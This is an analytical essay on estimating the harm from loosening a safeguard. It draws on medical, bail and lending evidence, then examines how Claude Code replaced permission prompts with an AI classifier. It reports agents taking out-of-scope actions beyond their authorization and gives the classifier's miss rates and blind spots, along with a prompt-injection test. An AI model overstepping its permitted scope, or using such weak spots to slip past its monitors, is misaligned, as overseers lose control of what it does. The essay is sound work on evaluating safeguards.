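Researchers have rarely been able to check a forecast for a new hospital treatment policy against what happened, because nobody would adopt an untested policy just to test an estimate. A prominent example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. It learned from hospital records how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give, choosing among 25 dose combinations every four hours. The researchers estimated that its choices were better on average than the doctors' own. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

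In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used sepsis treatment to explain why such estimates are weak. If a policy recommends a single dose at each decision, importance sampling gives zero weight to every patient whose doctors ever chose a different one. Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose four times out of five. Over 72 hours, or 18 decisions, only about 2% of patients match throughout, so an estimate from 1,000 patients depends on about 18 of them. These few patients may also be unusual. If doctors gave low doses to patients who were already recovering, a policy that recommends low doses will look better than it is.

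Komorowski and colleagues responded to reviews of their work in 2019 with a fuller account of their methods. The account could clarify how they had reached their estimate, but only results from new patients could show whether it was right. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor and colleagues examined the narrower question of how often the AI Clinician recommended something that clinicians would consider hazardous. It did so less often than human doctors in three of four predefined scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. This check doesn't require knowing what would have happened under treatments that patients never received. A company could similarly count the band calls that would delete production data, though the count would miss hazards that nobody had listed.

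Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, propose a stricter statistical test, under which the existing policy stays in place until a bootstrap lower bound on the new policy's value exceeds the existing policy's value. They use fresh test data in each round and demonstrate the method on medical records, among other tasks. The guarantee is only approximate, and the method doesn't create overlap between the logged actions and those the new policy would take. The problem that Gottesman and colleagues described therefore remains. The 2026 sepsis evaluation had 500 patients but an effective sample size of 1.9.

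An average can also hide harm to particular groups. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, a policy that always used tools heavily had a higher average value on the logs but harmed some users, especially those with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The pilot had only seven users, so the affected groups were tiny, but a company should still check whether the harm from its looser gate would fall mainly on one team or type of customer.

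### Bail: learning from lenient judges

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem in their paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their way around it relies on some judges being more lenient than others:

1. Find a court that assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.
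2. Take the defendants whom the lenient judges released, whose later behavior is on record.
3. Use a risk model to choose which of them to jail as well, until the share released is the same as for a stricter judge.
4. Compare the failures among those still free with the failures among the people the stricter judge released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that a risk model in New York City could reduce missed court dates, which the paper counts as crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. Both figures involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. The comparison with lenient judges does not need that step, because the model only chooses whom to jail from among people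 who were released.

For the same reason, the method can evaluate stricter rules more easily than looser ones. Suppose that the coding company assigns band calls to reviewers at random, and that the most lenient reviewer approves half of them. If that reviewer handled all 12,000 calls, the 6,000 approved calls would cause an estimated 30 harms. The company can estimate the harm from any rule that allows only some of those approved calls. But the proposed gate would also allow the 6,000 calls that the reviewer would refuse, so the total could be anywhere from 30 to 6,030.

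Narrowing that range requires extrapolation. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the differences between judges to estimate what would happen under a judge who released almost everyone. Suppose the company also has a stricter reviewer who approves a quarter of the band, with 10 harms on the same scale. Going from a quarter to a half then raises the total from 10 to 30. If each further quarter adds another 20, running the whole band would cause 70 harms. If each further quarter triples the total, it would cause 270, which is above the ceiling. Two reviewers are too few to tell which pattern is right. A reviewer who approved nearly everything would help, but that comes close to adopting the looser gate.

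### Lending: what rejected applicants would have done

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. One method fits a model to accepted applicants and extrapolates to rejected ones. Another gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. Lenders can seldom check these estimates, because that would mean lending to people they expect to default.

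In *Does reject inference really improve the performance of application scoring models?*, Crook and Banasik (2004) used records from a lender that, unusually, had accepted almost everyone who applied. They could therefore fit models as if the riskier applicants had been rejected, then test them against what those applicants actually did. A model fitted only to the accepted applicants left only modest room for improvement even when the simulated rule rejected a very large share of applicants, and very little at lower rejection rates. Extrapolation made little difference, and reweighting did no better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

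Extrapolation worked poorly because the model assigns outcomes to rejected applicants from its own predictions, so training on those outcomes mostly reinforces the same predictions. A company would have the same problem if it labeled its blocked calls with a model fitted to allowed calls.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) describes a later method, which uses a simpler model to label only some of the rejected applicants. The method beat earlier forms of reject inference in a test on 1,967 applicants to whom a lender had granted loans without its usual screening. As at Stripe, the lender had to accept some risky cases to find out whether the method worked.

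Tests of credit models usually measure how well the models separate good borrowers from bad ones, not how accurately they predict the number of defaults. A model could rank every call in the band correctly and still predict half as many harms as would occur.

### How far the record carries over to agents

The benchmarks are most useful for showing what makes estimators fail, such as poor propensities, sparse logs and large policy changes. Their error figures don't carry over to serious harms, because they mostly concern clicks or rewards, which are far more common. Bing's test is closest in form to moving a gate's threshold, but it doesn't capture how a blocked agent often tries another route. Bail and lending records have the most similar gaps, but each case involves one main decision instead of a long series of actions.

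There is very little direct evidence about agents. Liu and colleagues tested whether their estimates ranked agents correctly, but not whether the estimated amounts of harm were accurate. AGENT-RISK compared forecasts with live runs, but for tighter gates. Deployment Simulation forecast the effects of a new model, and Waymo's later driverless record involved different software and roads. None of these studies used logs made under a strict agent safeguard to forecast the harm from a looser one, then loosened the safeguard and counted the harm that followed.

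A company can start building that record itself by writing down a forecast before every pilot. Suppose three pilots each have a forecast of six harms. If the forecasts are right, the chance of seeing 26 or more harms in total is less than 5%. If the true rate is twice the forecast, the chance is over 95%. Three small pilots could therefore reveal a consistent twofold underestimate, if the harms are independent and reviewers find them all.

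| Setting | Estimator | Error | Was the true outcome observed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated tasks | 33 estimators | the most reliable was near the best in 30% of cases | yes, in simulation |
| Mostly simulated robots | several types | rank correlation of 0.69 with good coverage, 0.25 with poor coverage | yes, in simulation |
| Fashion recommendations | doubly robust with shrunken weights | 9% to 12% of the click rate with 300,000 records, 22% to 73% with 10,000 | yes, live |
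| Criteo's recommendations | capped weights, corrected by context | 44% of predicted improvements were not real | yes, in 39 live tests |
| Music playlists | weights that include some earlier tracks | 0.19 tracks, when shuffles differed by at most 0.23 | yes, live |
| Bing's minimum score for ads | importance weighting | close match for a small change | yes, live |
| Sepsis treatment | importance weighting and related methods | unknown | no, only outcomes under the doctors' treatment |
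| Bail in New York City | risk model, checked against lenient judges | unknown for people whom judges jailed | only for people whom judges released |
| Consumer lending | reject inference | little or no gain from the older methods | yes, where a lender accepted nearly everyone |
| Looser safeguard on an AI agent | none tested | unknown | no |

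## A real case: replacing permission prompts in Claude Code

In 2026 Anthropic replaced permission prompts with an AI classifier as the default safeguard in Claude Code. The company published much of its evidence for the change, and other researchers have since tested the classifier.

### For whom the change was a loosening

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the classifier in March as an optional preview. In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Recent versions now start in it on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions that reach beyond the project's files. Edits inside the project run without review, though most of them need the user's approval in manual mode.

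A developer who used to read every prompt carefully now relies on a model that sometimes makes the wrong decision. In March, Anthropic called this "arguably a regression". For a developer who had turned the prompts off, the change tightens the safeguard. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules.

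Many other users see the prompts, and by August they were approving 97% of them. That doesn't prove they are careless. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. To know whether the classifier is looser than these users, Anthropic had to find out how many dangerous actions the users stop.

### What the March tests measured

Anthropic published three tests when it launched auto mode. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals calculated from its figures.

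| Cases | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees | blocked 0.4% of benign actions | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | missed 17% | 8.2% to 30.3% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | missed 5.7% | 4.3% to 7.3% |

The first test measures how often the classifier gets in the way of Anthropic's own staff. It says almost nothing about danger.

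The second figure is closest to what an operator wants to know, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in twelve to nearly one in three. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and if the classifier tends to overlook the same things as people, its real miss rate is higher. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier and to decide what information it should receive, which usually makes a result look better than it would on new cases.

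The count itself is slightly uncertain. The interval assumes 9 misses out of 52, but Anthropic also reports a 6.6% miss rate for the classifier's first stage on the same set, and no whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The third test has a narrow interval because it has many cases. But the cases are invented and cover one kind of harm, and the test doesn't measure how often an agent would attempt anything like them.

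None of the three tests included a human reviewer, so they could not show whether replacing human review with the classifier would raise or lower harm.

### People and the classifier judging the same commands

Anthropic's August evidence made that comparison. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

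| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The band contains only the 6 commands that testers refused and the classifier allowed. The classifier stopped 800 others that testers allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

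Because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, differences between users or tasks can't explain the gap. It is harder to say how far the result applies to working developers. Having none of their own code at stake may have made the testers careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The inserted commands were also blatant, while real overreach arises from the task and can look like part of it. Still, developers would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier on this test.

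The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend among working developers. In 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, conducted by 400 people, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects. The study covers finished code, which reviewers have more time to assess than a permission prompt.

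A company shouldn't assume that engineers who are careful with code are also careful with permission prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who had heard of more incidents were no more careful.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands. Switching to auto mode would therefore loosen the safeguard for someone who really does stop 95% of dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

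### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

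This comparison uses real work and real harm, which the tester study doesn't. But it is much weaker evidence about what caused the difference.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto-mode sessions, again including all 63 harmful ones, the share is 2.4%, even though the harm rate is the same. They might flag more auto-mode sessions because those sessions are longer or contain blocked attempts. Publishing the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode would largely settle whether the harm rates differ.

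Users also chose their mode, and their choice may have depended on the work. In March Anthropic advised against using auto mode as a substitute for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure, and anyone who followed that advice kept the riskiest work in manual mode. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production systems and 1% of the rest, whatever the mode. The published figures would then result if 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto-mode sessions touched production. That is a large difference, so confounding would have to be strong to explain the whole gap, but it could easily explain part of it.

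Other differences could make auto mode look worse, since longer sessions give an agent more chances to do harm. People also didn't review every command under "manual approval", because standing rules let many run without a prompt. The 6.3% figure describes manual mode as people had set it up, so it is useful for choosing a default but is weak evidence about attentive review.

### How 17% and 81% can both be right

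Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode soon after its launch in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or code branches. Many of the requests didn't make clear exactly which items the agent was allowed to touch, but an answer key listed the permitted items for every request.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%. Fifty-one of the 142 were edits inside the project, which the classifier by design never reviews. It missed 64 of the other 91, or 70%. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no safeguard and 32.8% with auto mode, a difference of four tasks.

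A miss rate is an average over a particular set of dangerous actions, so it changes with the set. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of blatant overreach and 80% of cases where the request leaves the limits unclear. Its overall miss rate is 17% if one dangerous action in ten is of the unclear kind, and 80% if all of them are. Ji and colleagues likewise say that their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

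Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code and two other agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%). Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that a reviewer could apply only by already knowing them, because they appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key might permit deleting only the user's own files when the request didn't say so.

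When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same 24 actions, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell to 8%. This should be compared with 67%, not 54%, because the classifier missed 67% when the actions were resubmitted with the original requests. In a third round, it missed 10 of the 24 (42%). Its verdicts vary enough between runs that a single pass over a few dozen cases can be off by ten percentage points or more.

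A company's miss rate therefore depends on how its staff write requests. If they usually say which files and services the agent may touch, the rate may be closer to 8% than to 81%. However, Yang and colleagues took their added rules from the answer key, so those rules were more complete than most people's would be.

### From a miss rate to a harm rate

A classifier can only miss actions that an agent attempts. If an agent attempts r dangerous actions per million calls and a safeguard misses a share m of them, then

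dangerous actions that run, per million calls = r × m

and replacing one safeguard with another changes that number by

r × (m_new − m_old)

The table assumes that both safeguards check every call and that every dangerous action that runs does harm. The careful reviewer, who misses 5%, is hypothetical.

| Dangerous actions attempted per million calls | Harms with the classifier (misses 17%) | With a careful reviewer (misses 5%) | With the paid testers (missed 86.4%) |
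|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 5 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 170 | 50 | 864 |
| 10,000 | 1,700 | 500 | 8,640 |

Replacing the careful reviewer adds 12, 120 or 1,200 harms, depending on the row. Under the running example's ceiling of 250 extra harms, the first two would be acceptable. But if the classifier misses 30.3%, the top of the exact interval, the second row rises to 253, which is over the ceiling. Replacing reviewers like the paid testers reduces harm in every row.

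Yang and colleagues' results show that outcomes depend heavily on how many out-of-scope actions an agent proposes. Codex's classifier missed 93% of these actions, less than twice Claude Code's 54%. But Codex also proposed three and a half times as many of them, so 54 of its 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes, compared with 13 of Claude Code's. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the rules stated, none of the three agents proposed anything out of scope, so no out-of-scope change could get through, whatever the classifiers' miss rates.

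A similar effect limits what one of Anthropic's security tests can show. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test whether hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads could make it do harm. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But even with every permission check off, only 0.09% succeeded, or about 2 in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The agents almost never followed the instructions, so the classifier had very little to stop.

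The attempt rate in ordinary use is hard to find. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that agents acted without authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of test runs, but its tests create situations in which an agent should ask first. Counting the classifier's blocks doesn't reveal the rate either. Anthropic cites one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the classifier is working. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block, so false positives alone could produce that figure.

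The number of blocked actions is an upper bound on the number of dangerous actions the classifier caught. OpenAI, which has added a similar automatic reviewer to Codex, reports that 99.93% of all actions went ahead in its internal use. The reviewer therefore caught at most 700 dangerous actions per million. If it misses 17% of dangerous actions, at most 143 per million got through. If it misses 93%, as in Yang and colleagues' test, the upper bound is 9,300 per million. OpenAI's traffic contained too few dangerous cases to measure the miss rate directly, so OpenAI used synthetic ones.

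To estimate the attempt rate, a company would have to review a random sample of allowed calls as well as the blocked ones. It would also need the rate to decide how strict to make the classifier. Anthropic's classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks what the first one flags. Adding the second stage loosens the safeguard. It cuts mistaken blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of benign calls, but raises misses on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Per million calls, it releases about 81,000 harmless ones. If agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions per million calls, it also lets through about 104 more of them, or one for every 780 harmless calls released. If they attempt 100, it lets through one more for every 7,800.

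### A study that would have answered the question

Anthropic could have assigned the default at random when it made the change. Half of eligible accounts would have started in auto mode in August, and the other half would have kept the prompts for a few more months. Both safeguards were already in wide use, so the delay would have added little risk.

Everyone at a company should be in the same group, since colleagues share code and habits. Users who switch modes should still count in the group they started in, because excluding them would bring back the self-selection that weakens the flagged-session comparison. The analysis would then estimate the effect of changing the default, which was the decision Anthropic faced.

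The main outcome would be serious unrequested harm per user per month. Harm per session or per call could mislead, because auto mode leads to longer sessions and possibly more work. Reviewers would grade all flagged sessions and a suitably weighted random sample of the others. The logs should be edited to hide from reviewers, as far as possible, which mode each session used. Follow-up has to last long enough for delayed harms to appear.

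Suppose serious harm affects 10 in 10,000 users a month with prompts and 4 in 10,000 with the classifier, roughly the ratio in the flagged sessions. If harms are independent, a one-month trial would need about 30,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The expected number of harms would be 30 in the prompt group and 12 in the classifier group. Few companies could run a trial that large on their own staff, but the supplier of a widely used agent could.

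An average over all users could still hide harm to the careful ones. Before the trial, Anthropic could measure how closely users check prompts with the method from its tester study, occasionally showing consenting users a fake prompt that runs nothing, whichever option they click. It could then report the effect of auto mode separately for users who catch most of the fake prompts and those who catch few.

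A company that can't run the trial can still test its engineers with fake prompts. If they stopped 14 of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 8% to 22%. That is far below the classifier's 89% in the tester study, but a fair comparison would require running the classifier on the same prompts.

The actual rollout offers a weaker substitute for random assignment. Anthropic changed the default for Pro, Max and Team customers on August 14 and left Enterprise and API customers on the old one for a while. Comparing how harm changed in the two groups would remove any constant difference between them, but the result could still be distorted by anything else that changed in only one group at about the same time, such as its mix of customers or work.
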